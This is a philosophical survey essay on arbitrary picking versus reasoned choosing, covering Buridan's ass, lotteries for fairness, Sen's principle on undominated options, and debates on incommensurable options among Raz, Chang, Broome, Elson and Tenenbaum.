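Strickland's own solution is better. Some random devices don't need anyone to match their outcomes to the options. If you put two dates into a machine that mixes and ejects lottery balls, you can eat the one that comes out. A device that swings round and points at one of them would also work.

Using the machine still involves some picking. Someone has to press the button at a particular moment, and pressing it a fraction of a second later might have brought out the other date. Strickland considers a similar worry, that God might have several equally good random procedures to pick from, and answers that God could run them all, pool the results and repeat until one option was ahead. That answer doesn't help with the timing, because even a person who used several machines couldn't press the same button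 for the first time at two different moments.

### Is random selection the only reasonable response?

Rescher called random selection the "only reasonable procedure" when preferences are symmetrical. His argument, which Strickland sets out, uses al-Ghazali's man with the two dates. The man could leave both dates because he has no preference, use a procedure that favours one of them, or select at random. If he leaves both, he gets nothing. A procedure that favours one would get him a date, but Rescher thinks it irrational, presumably because neither date deserves to be favoured. Rescher therefore concludes that the man should select at random.

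Strickland objects that taking neither option is sometimes best. Suppose a psychopath offers to shoot you through the left temple or the right, and won't fire until you say which. You should obviously not answer. But one condition of Ullmann-Margalit's bowl of candies example is that you would rather have one than none, and the psychopath case doesn't meet it. When that condition holds, Rescher is right to rule out taking neither.

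Rescher is less convincing about procedures that favour one option. The shopper's rule favours left-hand cans and gets her soup every time. She would be irrational if she thought those cans were better, but she doesn't. It isn't clear that Rescher would object to her rule. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), an economist's blog post, argues that he confuses two ideas of randomness. In one sense, a selection is random if the evidence favours each option equally. In the other, randomness is a property of the selecting device, which can be tested. The left-hand rule is random only in the first sense, since anyone who has shopped with her can predict what she'll take. Rescher's own policy of taking the first-mentioned option suggests that he would accept a rule like hers. If he wouldn't, he needs to explain why she should bother to toss a coin.

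Rescher also allowed people to randomise in their heads when little is at stake. He admitted that unrecognised biases might intrude, but pointed out that coins can be biased too. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* calls this naive, because people who try to produce random numbers in their heads show very marked biases. The post also describes a way to correct for a coin's bias. You toss the coin twice, count heads-then-tails as one result and tails-then-heads as the other, and start again if the tosses match. If the chance of heads is p, each order has a chance of p(1 − p), so the two results are equally likely. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, each has a chance of 24 per cent. This removes the coin's bias, but you still have to decide which option goes with which result.

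Randomising sometimes helps, and *Why Be Random?* defends two reasons for doing it. One is that the best-looking option you know of may involve randomising. The other is that a random device provably helps an agent with limited memory, even if she is otherwise ideal. For example, someone might be looking for a key that is in one of two drawers, but forget after each attempt which drawer she has just opened. If she always opens the left-hand drawer and the key is in the other one, she will never find it. If she tosses a coin each time, her chance of not finding it in ten attempts is about one in a thousand.

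The shopper takes one can, and any can will do, so she has no such use for a coin. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that if the options leave a preference gap, a policy of always randomising can lead an agent through a chain of decisions that loses money, and that deliberately selecting one of the options avoids the loss.

Rescher's view is stronger when the options are people. He thought random selection was the only wholly satisfactory way to decide fairly between equivalent claims. Unlike dates, two patients who need the same kidney have claims, and a hospital that always gave it to the patient in the left-hand bed would owe the other one an explanation. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* is sceptical even here, because people who lose a draw often complain that their luck was unfair. But they had the same chance as the winner.

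### Neurath's auxiliary motive

Otto Neurath, a social scientist who became a leader of the Vienna Circle, gave a different argument for drawing lots in 1913. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he held that uncertainty and decision are intrinsic to scientific practice. The title of his paper refers to Descartes's advice that travellers lost in a forest should keep walking in one direction, even if they first picked it by chance. Neurath used the term "auxiliary motive" for whatever gets such travellers moving. It ends the deadlock but leaves the options as evenly balanced as before. He thought drawing lots was its purest form.

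Stoeltzner (2001), in *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass*, explains that Neurath extended the problem from everyday life to science, where two theories may be equally rational to accept. A scientist who refuses to use an auxiliary motive wastes resources and risks what Neurath called pseudorationalism, roughly, claiming that reason has settled a question when it hasn't.

This suggests an advantage of lots that Rescher's argument leaves out. If a committee funds one of two equally promising projects because it came first on the list, its members may later persuade themselves that it was the more promising one. They would find that harder if they had drawn lots. The same self-deception would do little damage in a choice of soup.

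### Stone's four forms

The political theorist Peter Stone separates several ways of selecting that writers on picking often lump together. In *The Concept of Picking* (2011), he notes that an agent's reasons sometimes fail to single out one option, so she must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons. He distinguishes this from following a hunch and from tossing a coin. His 2014 article "Non-Reason-Based Decision-Making" describes four ways to select once the reasons an agent knows of have run out. They differ in whether the process takes place inside the agent and in whether it aims to find the option she would have most reason to take if she knew more.

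| | Does not aim to track reasons | Aims to track reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inside the agent** | picking | judging |
| **Outside the agent** | randomising | deferring |

Stone uses "picking" more narrowly than Sunstein, who includes both flipping a coin and taking a job in Florida because the sun happens to be shining.

Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar town wants dinner. After ruling out places that are closed or too expensive, she is left with an Italian restaurant and a Thai one, and she can't say which would suit her better. If she walks into the Italian restaurant because she happens to be facing it, she has picked in Stone's sense. If she tosses a coin, she has randomised, though she first had to pick which restaurant would be heads. If the Italian restaurant feels right and she trusts the feeling, she has judged. She may have unconsciously noticed the full tables and contented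 faces. If she follows the advice of her hotel receptionist, who has eaten at both, she has deferred.

She might end up at the same table in all four cases, but different things can go wrong. If the food is terrible, she can say that her hunch or the receptionist misled her, but it would be odd to say this of the coin. The hunch and the receptionist are useful only if she would enjoy one meal more than the other. Otherwise, asking wastes her time. But if one of the kitchens is dreadful, walking into whichever restaurant she is facing gives her an even chance of a bad dinner, which asking might have prevented. The best method depends on why her reasons don't favor either restaurant, and she may not know why.

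Judging is close to choosing, because if the feeling leaves her preferring the Italian restaurant, she chooses it in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, even though she can't give a reason. Stone also separates picking from selecting on brute desire. A sudden craving for noodles is a preference, even if she can say little to defend it.

Stone distinguishes picking from randomising, and so corrects the 1977 paper, which describes a person who picks as having become, in a sense, a chance device. He says picks are arbitrary but not random. They are arbitrary because the agent has no reason to take that option over the others. To be random, they would have to come from a process that is unpredictable in the right way, and the left-hand shopper's process isn't. Even people who follow no rule when they pick have measurable biases.

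With soup or dinner, these biases hardly matter. But suppose a doctor has one kidney to transplant and two patients with equal claims to it. If he simply picked a patient, his likes and dislikes could influence him without his realising it, and he might favour the one who reminds him of his brother. That gives him a good reason not to pick between them himself. A lottery shuts out bad reasons along with good ones, and in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) Stone treats this as the main argument for using one.

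## Is it rational to pick arbitrarily?

Getting her soup doesn't show that a shopper who picks a can arbitrarily acted rationally, since people also get what they want by acting on superstitions. The dispute is over whether taking that can is rationally permissible or unjustified. Nobody claims that she is rationally required to take that can rather than another.

### The cost of taking nothing

The main argument that picking is permissible starts from what happens to someone who refuses to do it. Applied to the ass, it goes like this:

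1. Taking either bale is better than taking neither.
2. The ass can't take a bale without taking a particular one.
3. So it has a reason to take one of them, though no reason to take this one rather than that one.
4. If it has good reason to take one of them, and neither is worse than the other, it may take either.

Step 1 is true in the hay and soup examples, but it fails when a psychopath offers to shoot you through one temple or the other. Strickland adds that a good God faced with two equally dreadful worlds would create neither.

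Step 2 is true of taking a bale but not of deciding to take one, because the ass can decide to eat before anything settles which bale it will eat from. Something must settle which bale it gets, but the ass need not pick one. A farmer could push a bale under its nose.

Step 3 can look like a trick, because a reason to take one or the other doesn't seem to be a reason to take the left one. Medieval logicians, including Buridan, discussed a similar puzzle about a man who owes someone a horse. He owes no particular horse, but he can only pay by handing over a particular one. If he hands over the grey mare, he has paid in full, and his creditor can't complain that he never owed her that one. In the same way, the ass satisfies its reason to eat by eating from the left-hand bale, though it had no special reason to eat from that one.

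This is what Averroes said about the dates, with the steps written out. Most of the disagreement is about step 4.

### Must a reason favour one option over its rival?

Someone might object that to justify an act, you need a reason to do it rather than any of the alternatives. This turns Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason into a rule about justification. If you ask the shopper why she took this can and not the one beside it, "I wanted soup" doesn't answer the question. On this view, a reason that supports both cans equally doesn't justify taking either one.

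Strickland tests the objection by treating starvation as a third option. He says that if the case is considered purely as a logical puzzle, the ass has no sufficient reason to go left or right, so staying put is the only rational outcome. He thinks a robot programmed to approach haystacks would stay put if it measured the two distances as equal. But a hungry ass can reject starvation, and a normal one will, because starving is the worst thing it could do. If it then dithers until it dies, it allows the outcome it has rejected.

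| What the ass does | As a logical puzzle | Once it has rejected starving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| goes left | irrational | irrational |
| goes right | irrational | irrational |
| takes neither | rational | irrational |

The objector's rule therefore makes everything the ass can do irrational, even though it must do something. An objector could accept this and say that some situations offer only irrational options. But then eating would be no more rational than starving, which the ass knows is worse, so it seems better to give up the rule.

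Strickland gives up only part of it. He thinks the ass may fall back on what he calls an insufficient reason, meaning one that a better reason would normally defeat. In his example, a man with liver disease has a reason to cut down on alcohol and a better reason to stop drinking altogether. But this isn't much like the ass's situation, because the ass's reason to eat from the left-hand bale is matched only by an equal reason to eat from the other. Calling the first reason insufficient because the second equals it assumes that an equal reason can defeat it.

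Strickland also denies that the ass may simply pick, and says it should let an external random device decide. But a man who uses a lottery machine to decide which of two dates to eat still has to pick when to press the button. If he may pick that moment arbitrarily, it's hard to see why he may not pick a date the same way.

Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, holds that it is "perfectly reasonable" to choose an option without a sufficient reason for it. She treats this as a separate question from whether the ass can select at all. She also points out that the ass's situation seems to differ from its theoretical analogue. In the case of belief, for example, a detective whose evidence points equally to two suspects should not pick one and believe that he did it.

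The argument that picking is rational because taking nothing would be worse suggests why the two cases differ. The detective can suspend judgement, and unlike the ass, she doesn't starve if she takes neither option. But suppose she has one officer and two houses to search, and the thief will be gone within the hour. She has to send the officer somewhere, so she may pick a house, though she still shouldn't believe that the thief is in it.

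Stone answers the objection by saying that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. Someone who chose an option should be able to say what favoured it over the rest, while someone who picked can say that she had good reason to take one of the options and that her reasons had already ruled out all the options they could. Her reasoning isn't flawed just because she can't explain why she took that option, since no reason favoured it over the others that remained.

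Someone who picks arbitrarily can still go wrong. Suppose a patient picks between two surgeons when ten minutes of reading would have shown him that one surgeon's patients die twice as often as the other's. He can't defend himself by saying that he saw no difference, because he had good reason to look for one and plenty of time to find it.

### From ties to gaps

The two bales are equally good, so neither is worse. In the graduate's case, neither the banking job nor the artist's job is worse, but they aren't equally good. As written, Step 4 applies whenever neither option is worse, so it covers her case too. Whether it should cover her case is much more controversial than whether it should cover the bales.

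Sen thinks Buridan's ass should pick one of the haystacks even without a reason to prefer it. He is less interested in the version where the ass is indifferent between the stacks, since it can't lose by taking either. In the version he prefers, the ass cannot rank them. Neither stack is then optimal, but both are undominated and decidedly better than starving, so Sen concludes that the ass should not wait for an optimal option.

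The general principle behind this is that an agent may take any option if she prefers no available alternative to it. Bradley calls this principle "maximality is sufficient for permission" in *Pick the sugar*. It is the permissive half of Gustafsson's Maximization Rule.

The principle can permit an option that is not best on any weighting. The graduate gives pay between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight and interest the rest. Banking scores 8 for pay and 2 for interest, and the artist's job scores 2 for pay and 8 for interest. Suppose a school offers her a teaching job that scores 4.9 on both, so its total is 4.9 on any weighting. With 60 per cent on pay, banking totals 5.6 and the artist's job 4.4, and with 40 per cent these totals are swapped. She therefore prefers neither of the other jobs to teaching, and the principle permits her to take it. Yet teaching is not best on any weighting,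 because one of the other two jobs always totals at least 5.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that would exclude the teaching job. Under his rule, a rational agent may take any option that comes out best on at least one way of evaluating the options that she regards as permissible, but no others. One argument for the rule is that a fair coin toss between banking and art has an expected score of 5 on every weighting, which is better than the teaching job's 4.9. Bradley, however, wants to allow compromises. The teaching job is never more than 0.7 behind the best offer, whereas each of the other two can be 1.2 behind. Someone who is unsure how much pay should count might sensibly want that protection.

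### Jitendranath's objection

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, thinks Sen's principle is false. He calls a situation a hard choice if the agent has no rationally justified option, and he argues that gaps produce hard choices when they leave no option optimal.

A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that only one of her two children will live, and that she must say which. She can't rank the two outcomes, so both are undominated, and Sen's principle implies that she is justified in naming either child. Jitendranath's first argument against the principle is that this implication is very counterintuitive.

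Saying that Sophie has a justified option does sound terrible. But in William Styron's novel, where the case comes from, both children will be killed if she refuses to answer, and it's hard to say that she would act irrationally by saving one of them. Calling her act justified doesn't mean that it solves her problem, or that she won't blame herself for the rest of her life. It is also hard to attribute the horror of her situation to the gap. Jitendranath accepts that an agent with an optimal option has a justified one, and tied options can both be optimal. If Sophie ranked the two outcomes as exactly equal, she would have a justified option by his account, but her situation would be just as horrible, so the horror is poor evidence about gaps.

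Jitendranath's second argument is a proof that assumes hard choices exist and adds a principle about enlarging a menu. If a menu is not a hard choice, and choosing between a new option and any justified option on that menu wouldn't be hard either, then adding the new option doesn't make the menu hard. He illustrates the principle with a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis when a nurse asks whether the patient might have COVID-19 instead. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, the nurse's question can't make her choice hard.

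He then shows that these two assumptions contradict Sen's principle:

- A menu with a single option isn't hard, because the option is undominated and so, by Sen's principle, justified.
- Suppose that no menu of n options is hard, and add another option, y.
- Nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other, so any pair contains an undominated option. Choosing between y and a justified option from the old menu is therefore not hard.
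- By the principle about enlarging menus, the new menu isn't hard either. So no finite menu is hard, and hard choices don't exist.

The proof is valid, but it adds little to the case against picking across gaps. If an agent's preferences are not circular, every finite menu contains an undominated option, so Sen's principle alone implies that she always has a justified option. The principle about enlarging menus is needed only if her preferences are circular. Otherwise, the proof shows only that Sen's principle conflicts with the assumption that some situations offer no justified option, and supporters of Sen already reject that assumption. Jitendranath says that rejecting it begs the question unless one has very decisive considerations. But what the agent loses by taking nothing is supposed to be such a consideration, so his argument depends heavily on his answer to it.

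The first of his two answers is that the harm of starving gives the ass a reason to rank the haystacks equally. He says that if the ass assessed its situation correctly, it would see the haystacks as tied rather than unranked.

But knowing that two options are both better than a third doesn't tell you how they compare with each other. Suppose the graduate's only alternative to the two jobs is unemployment, which scores zero for both pay and interest. Both jobs beat it on every weighting. Yet raising banking's pay score from 8 to 9 doesn't make her prefer it to the artist's job, which it would do if the two jobs were equally good.

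Sen suggests that an agent can treat undominated options *as if* they were equally good, but this only describes how she may act. She must also limit this treatment to a single menu. If the graduate carried these equalities from one menu to the next, she would have to count the original banking job as equal to the better-paid one.

Jitendranath's second answer is that an agent who knows everything relevant already considered the cost of taking nothing when she ranked her options, and her ranking still had a gap. If she didn't know about the cost, learning of it may close the gap, but then one of her options becomes optimal and she no longer needs Sen's principle. Until that happens, he says, she should keep inquiring.

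A fully informed agent has already considered what happens if she chooses neither haystack. She therefore knows that starving is worse than eating from either one, and Sen's argument relies only on that comparison.

Jitendranath gives a more troubling example, in which a doctor is treating COVID-19 before there is any established treatment. He could prescribe a combination of drugs that includes chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine, but the data are limited and inconclusive, and some studies report serious and even fatal heart problems. He can't rank prescribing the drugs against not prescribing them.

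The argument that taking nothing is worse than taking either option does not cover this case. The ass has a third option, taking neither haystack, that is worse than the other two, but the doctor can only prescribe or not prescribe, so the argument's first premise does not apply to him. A defender of Sen needs a different argument, and the best available is that the doctor must do one or the other. If neither were permissible, he would act wrongly whatever he did, even though he had made no mistake.

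Jitendranath is right that the doctor should look for more evidence if he can, but Sen can agree. If the patient is stable and trial results are due next week, waiting for them is a third option, and if the doctor prefers it to deciding now, it dominates the other two options. If the patient is getting worse, waiting amounts to not prescribing.

Jitendranath doesn't object to all arbitrary picking. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, he thinks she may treat all three as equally good and take any of them. So she may pick when she prefers another available option to whatever she takes, but not when a gap in her preferences leaves her with several options and nothing she likes better. This seems backwards, since the graduate who takes the banking job can at least say that she had no offer she preferred. Jitendranath defends the asymmetry by deriving the permission to pick within a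 cycle from principles about how selections from small menus should fit with selections from larger ones. The principles are plausible when he illustrates them with teachers and university courses, but the asymmetry is still odd.

Bradley also rejects Sen's principle, but for a different reason and with less drastic results. In a tie, he says, any pick is rationally permissible, and rationality does not constrain how the agent makes it. Across a gap, he thinks some ways of picking are more rational than others, because careless picks in a series of decisions can leave the agent with less than she could have had. Being undominated is therefore not enough to make an option permissible. But his view gives the graduate no reason to refuse both jobs or, if she will never face a related decision, to avoid either one.

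### When picking is the wrong method

Even if an agent may take either option, it doesn't follow that she may decide by picking. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four methods, of which picking is only one, and the best method depends on the circumstances.

Suppose a hospital administrator must decide which of two patients with equally good claims to a kidney will get it. Letting the kidney go to waste would be worse than giving it to either patient, so by the argument that picking is better than taking nothing, he may give it to either. But Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* that a lottery shuts out bad reasons, which counts against the administrator picking a patient himself.

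A shopper with an unnoticed liking for cans near the light wrongs nobody, but a patient who missed out on a kidney because the administrator disliked his accent lost it for a reason that should never have counted. Even an administrator who is free of prejudice can't be certain that he is, and the patients have even less evidence. Drawing lots in front of witnesses shows that his feelings made no difference.

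The administrator has to compare the patients' claims before he holds the lottery. If one patient will die this week and the other can wait a year, an even draw would ignore an important difference in urgency. Some writers prefer weighted lotteries, in which a patient whose claim is twice as strong as the other's gets two chances in three. When the claims are equal, a weighted lottery is equivalent to tossing a coin.

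Others deny that fairness requires a lottery, even between equal claims. Stone's argument is compatible with that view because it depends on the risk that something improper will influence the administrator, a risk that exists whether or not the patients have a right to equal chances.

He could also keep his prejudices out by following a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever joined the waiting list first. But he, or someone else, would have to adopt the rule before he knew who the patients were. If he meets them both and then decides on alphabetical order, he may have chosen that rule because it favours the one he likes. Tossing a fair coin is safer, because both patients have the same chance whichever one he assigns to heads.

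Picking can be the wrong method even when no one has a competing claim. A medical researcher testing a new drug against a placebo is free to assign any particular volunteer to either group. But if she picks, she may give the drug to the healthier-looking volunteers without realising it, and then the drug will seem to work better than it does. Researchers therefore assign volunteers at random, and they often hide the next assignment from whoever enrols them, so that this person can't steer a volunteer towards one group by delaying the paperwork.

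## Should hard choices between unlike options be settled by picking?

If Sen is right, the graduate torn between banking and art may take either job, but few of her friends would advise her to toss a coin. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, describes the same tension in house hunting. A buyer has narrowed her search to a small place near work, a bigger one further away and one that needs repairs, and she can't rank them. She keeps deliberating rather than rolling a die, and most people would find that sensible. But nobody could criticise her for buying any of the three, so it isn't obvious why she should keep deliberating.

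People resist tossing a coin when the options differ in ways that matter a great deal to them. Unlikeness alone doesn't explain the reluctance. Elson imagines two bunches of bananas that cost a pound each, one riper and less bruised, the other bigger. Getting out a notebook and a food scale to compare them would be a waste of time. High stakes alone don't explain it either, because the prisoner facing two unmarked doors might as well toss a coin.

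Some of this resistance may just come from the pain of the choice. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, distinguishes decisions that are hard to bear from decisions that are hard to work out. A patient who must lose an arm to save his life faces a terrible decision that takes little thought, while a couple deciding whether to file their taxes jointly may need a lot of thought but feel no distress. If the graduate only dreaded giving up one of the two lives, her dread would be no argument against flipping a coin, because she will lose one of them however she decides.

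Tenenbaum thinks pain is only part of the explanation. Mary, a professor, has advised many colleagues about early retirement and concluded each time that neither retiring nor staying was better. Now she must decide for herself, and she has no reason to think her case is different. It would still be bizarre for her to go for one option without thinking. Tenenbaum concludes that people in Mary's position are often required to deliberate, not merely allowed to.

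### Perhaps one job is better

On the epistemic view, the first job is better than, worse than or equal to the second, but the graduate doesn't know which. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* lists this among the standard accounts of such cases, and Elson says Donald Regan defends a version of it. A career lasts for decades and has countless effects, so it would be surprising if anyone could see at a glance which of two careers was better. If she flipped a coin, she would have an even chance of getting the worse life, when another week's thought might have helped her avoid it.

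If this view is right, picking a career is guessing. Guessing makes sense only when finding out more would take too much time or effort, as it would have for the traveller with twenty hotels.

But someone who merely doesn't know which option is better should usually respond to a small improvement. Suppose the graduate thinks each job is equally likely to be the better one, and by the same amount. Then an extra 500 dollars a month at the bank should lead her to choose it, just as an extra cent in one of two equally promising sealed envelopes should lead someone to choose that envelope. A defender can reply that her estimates are too rough to balance so exactly. That may be true, but if rough estimates can explain why she is still torn, the values she is estimating might themselves be rough, and that could explain it too.

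Chang's example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea is also awkward for the epistemic view, because it is hard to say what fact you could be missing. You have tasted both, and the only question is which tastes better to you. You may deny that either does, and still deny it when the tea is replaced with a slightly more fragrant one.

Tenenbaum adds that Mary doesn't deliberate like someone checking a doubtful answer. An investor who is fairly sure that one portfolio is better, but wants to be surer, tends to check his calculations and the reliability of his sources. Mary instead thinks about her grandchild and her students, as she would have if she had never advised anyone.

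### Perhaps it is vague which job is better

John Broome agrees that there need be no hidden fact about which job is better, but he explains this by vagueness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, he begins by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those near the purple end are definitely not. The colours in between are borderline, neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder.

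The graduate's two jobs could be like this. Banking is better if pay deserves more than half the weight, and the artist's job is better if pay deserves less. If it is vague where the correct weight lies in her range of 40 to 60 per cent, it is also vague which job is better.

Broome contrasts this with what he calls hard incommensurateness, where it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. He once argued against it from a "collapsing principle": if x is definitely not better than y, but y is not definitely not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Elson found a counterexample. As a holiday destination, he prefers any large country to any that is not large, and he has no other preferences about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland,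 which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample, but thinks it works only because Elson's preference is so contrived.

He now relies more on the idea that these comparisons come in degrees. If the bank keeps raising its offer, the case for banking seems to get steadily stronger before it becomes decisive. Vagueness explains this easily. When banking's pay score is 8, banking is better on half of the range of weightings; at 9 it is better on about 70 per cent, and at 10 on about 86 per cent. If the incommensurateness were hard, raises over some stretch would make no difference to the comparison, or their effect would at least need explaining.

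Broome assumes that when the comparison between two options settles what an agent ought to do, she may take one if and only if the other is not better. So if it is vague whether the artist's job is better, it should also be vague whether the graduate may take the banking job. Elson reports that philosophers disagree about such cases. Some hold that both options are permissible, and others that it is indeterminate whether each of them is. Elson prefers the more lenient view because, whichever job the graduate takes, no critic can truly say that she ought to have taken the other.

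He compares her to someone who walks past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and has to say whether each one is tall. At some point she must switch from "no" to "yes". Picking one borderline man to switch at rather than the next seems harmless, and nobody could blame her for it.

The vagueness view has more trouble explaining why Mary should deliberate. Elson thinks that some of what looks like deliberation is puzzlement. In his example, someone asked to find the shortest tall man in a crowded room would probably hesitate, then settle on a man no better than their first guess. Tenenbaum replies that knowing a comparison is vague seems to be a reason to stop deliberating, since no amount of thought will favour one weighting over another. Puzzlement may explain why people hesitate, but not why they should. Mary would be careless to choose straight away, while someone who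 immediately pointed at a borderline man would do nothing wrong.

### Raz on eligibility and the will

Joseph Raz thinks that the options in such cases are incomparable, and that this is a normal part of acting for reasons. Elson describes two pictures of human action that Raz contrasts. In the first, which Raz calls rationalism, people normally do what they believe the strongest reason supports. In the second, the "classical conception" that Raz prefers, they normally do one of several things they consider rationally eligible, which in effect means undominated. The agent uses her reason to identify the eligible options, and her will settles which one she takes.

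Raz's case for the classical conception, as Elson reconstructs it, depends on the claim that only our desires could plausibly rank nearly all of the options that other considerations leave unranked. But Raz denies that desires provide reasons, so an agent's reasons will normally leave her with several eligible options.

Raz doesn't think this makes the decision unimportant. He writes that incomparability marks "the inability of reason to guide our action, not the insignificance of our choice" (quoted in Boot 2008, *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*). If someone asks the graduate why she took the banking job, she can mention the salary, which was a reason for banking and not for art. She can't say that the salary outweighed the freedom she would have had as an artist, but she still took the job for a reason. The shopper can't give a similar reason for taking one can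 instead of the one next to it.

Whether she picks the bank or chooses it depends on whether her will adds a preference for it. If she settles on it without coming to want it more, she has picked it, even though she had good reasons for it. In a passage Elson discusses, Raz says that the need to decide concentrates people's minds, so that they realise, or think they realise, that they want one option more. Elson says this doesn't match his own experience. He often seems to settle on something without forming a desire for it, and can see afterwards that the other option would have suited him just as well.

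Chang objects that the will can't justify the decision. As Boot reports her argument, if the will supplies a special reason, that reason was already among the things that mattered to the choice, so Raz is counting it twice. If the will is only a brute want, it can justify taking one option over another only when the choice between them doesn't much matter. But Raz needs the will only to settle the choice, because the job's eligibility already justifies taking it.

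### Chang on parity and commitment

Chang agrees that neither job is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that they are incomparable. She thinks they are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equally good. Her argument uses two careers, which Boot describes with scores. The well-paid career has a salary of 10 and a working environment of 5, and the pleasant one has a salary of 5 and an environment of 10. A third career, with a salary of 1 and an environment of 5, is plainly worse than the pleasant one, so those two are comparable. If the third career's salary rises one point at a time, it becomes the well-paid career after nine raises. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so the well-paid career must be comparable with the pleasant one too.

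Boot thinks the small changes do make a difference. At the start, the badly paid career is worse in both respects, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. Once its salary passes 5, it is better in one respect and worse in the other, and the dispute is about whether anyone can weigh the two. Chang answers that her argument applies only to comparisons that already involve such a trade-off. Boot replies that if the salary is only a few cents higher, we can ignore the difference and compare the environments alone, which we can't do once the difference is large. This doesn't prove that the careers are incomparable, nor does Boot claim that it does, but it shows that someone who thinks they are can resist Chang's argument.

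Parity matters to picking because, according to Chang, an agent whose options are on a par can commit herself to one of them and so create a new reason to take it. The reasons that the facts give her, which Chang calls given reasons, have already ruled out many other options, such as becoming a contract killer. Elson pictures the given reasons as the fence around a playground within which the agent decides for herself. She can also "drift" into an option without committing to it, and Chang remarks that law schools are full of people who did.

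This would explain why tossing a coin seems wrong even though both jobs are permissible. A coin toss would get the graduate a job, but not the reason that a commitment would have given her. The view would also explain why she continues to deliberate after weighing everything, since she still has to decide what to stand for. Chang treats the fact that such deliberation seems rational as evidence that people create reasons.

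Elson doubts this, because deliberation has other benefits. He once kept looking for travel insurance after finding what he took to be the best policy, and ended up buying it. The extra search made him surer that he wasn't making an expensive mistake. He also imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour to escape and is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot is better than locking him in a bathroom. The prisoner can sensibly spend the hour thinking it over, if only to plan for what might go wrong, and nobody would infer from this that he was creating reasons.

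### Is the commitment itself a pick?

Tenenbaum asks what could guide the graduate if she can commit herself to either banking or art. If her given reasons favoured committing to banking, he argues, then banking would have been better for her, and the jobs were not on a par after all. If she had already created a reason to commit to banking, we can ask why she created that one, and the same question arises again. The remaining possibility is that nothing favoured either commitment, in which case she picked one.

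The shopper who wanted to toss a coin faced the same difficulty in having to decide which can would be heads, and it arises for Elson too. He thinks that if desires provide reasons, we can sometimes change our reasons by changing what we want. If it is indeterminate which of two things you should do, he says, you may visit a therapist who strengthens your desire for the first, or her colleague who strengthens your desire for the second. You would still have to pick which therapist to visit.

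Chang could reply that the graduate commits to banking for the excitement and the salary, even though they don't outweigh what art offers. That seems right, but Raz can say the same about simply taking the job. If those reasons keep the commitment from being arbitrary, they also keep the selection from being arbitrary, and the graduate doesn't need to create a reason first. If they don't, then the graduate is picking when she commits.

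The objection shows that commitment doesn't let people avoid picking, but a commitment could still matter afterwards. Suppose two graduates join the bank, one after a coin toss and the other after committing herself, and a year later both get a slightly better offer from an art studio. If Chang is right, the one who committed has a reason to stay that the other lacks. That reason would be hard to identify in practice, because both may also have contracts, friends at work and a greater liking for banking than when they started. Elson does not object to reasons that come from a contract or a promise, since signing or promising changes the facts, but he finds it puzzling that an act of will could change how much the existing facts count.

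Boot concludes that the dispute between Raz and Chang makes no difference to the person deciding. On both views, she may take either job, isn't required to take one, and can't treat them as interchangeable. Her will settles the matter, which is what Boot means by calling the decision arbitrary. He compares renaming the relation to redescribing an untreatable disease, which doesn't make the disease curable. Broome's account leaves the person deciding in much the same position, and Boot quotes him as saying that "we must simply decide without the guidance of reason".

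Boot thinks individuals can accept this, because such decisions help make them who they are. He worries more about collective decisions, such as whether a government should favour economic growth or the environment. The losers can fairly ask why the decision went against them, and a divided public usually has no common will or identity for the decision to express.

Elson thinks philosophers have drawn too much from these cases. If the comparisons are vague, he argues, we can keep the ordinary view that people act for the strongest reasons, and accept that it is often indeterminate which reasons are strongest. We then need neither Raz's larger role for the will nor Chang's created reasons. But he grants that people will very often select between options when their reasons don't settle which to take. So he disagrees with Raz about how to describe human agency, but almost entirely agrees with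 him that people have to pick.

### What the coin leaves out

Tenenbaum has a different explanation of why Mary must deliberate. He thinks acting rationally means doing the right thing for the right reasons, a condition he takes from Kant. So whether an option is acceptable can depend on why the agent takes it. Suppose a menu offers asparagus soup, which is tasty and healthy; raw broccoli, which is healthier but not tasty; and a cheese soufflé, which is tastier but not healthy. You can reasonably order the soup because you want something both tasty and healthy. But ordering it only because it is tasty would be a mistake, since the soufflé is tastier.

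Mary knows that there is some good way to retire early and some good way to stay, but she doesn't yet know whether her own reason for retiring would be a good one. Suppose she deletes an email saying that staff can now work from Minnesota, then retires to be near her family there. Staying would have given her the same time with her family and more money. If she had retired to write a novel, the email might have made no difference.

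Mary's mistake is partly due to ignorance of the facts, since she would not have made it if she had read her email. But the example also shows how little she learns from being told that both options are permissible. She still has to work out what she would be retiring for, and whether she could get it without retiring.

This counts only against tossing the coin too early. Tenenbaum accepts that no further deliberation is needed when the grounds are clear, as when someone has time to save either a grandmother's portrait or a son's yearbook from a fire. If the graduate has worked out what she would do with each job and checked that the other wouldn't give her the same things, she may not need to deliberate further either.

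*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* proposes that a person may have a reason not to pick even when her reasons do not single out one option. Other accounts try to explain why these cases are hard by looking at the reasons for each option and how the options compare. The article argues that there can also be a "reason to choose", which need not come from any of the options and can come from the choice itself. For example, parents who like two names equally well may refuse to draw one from a hat because they think parents should decide on their child's name. Their reason doesn't favour either name.

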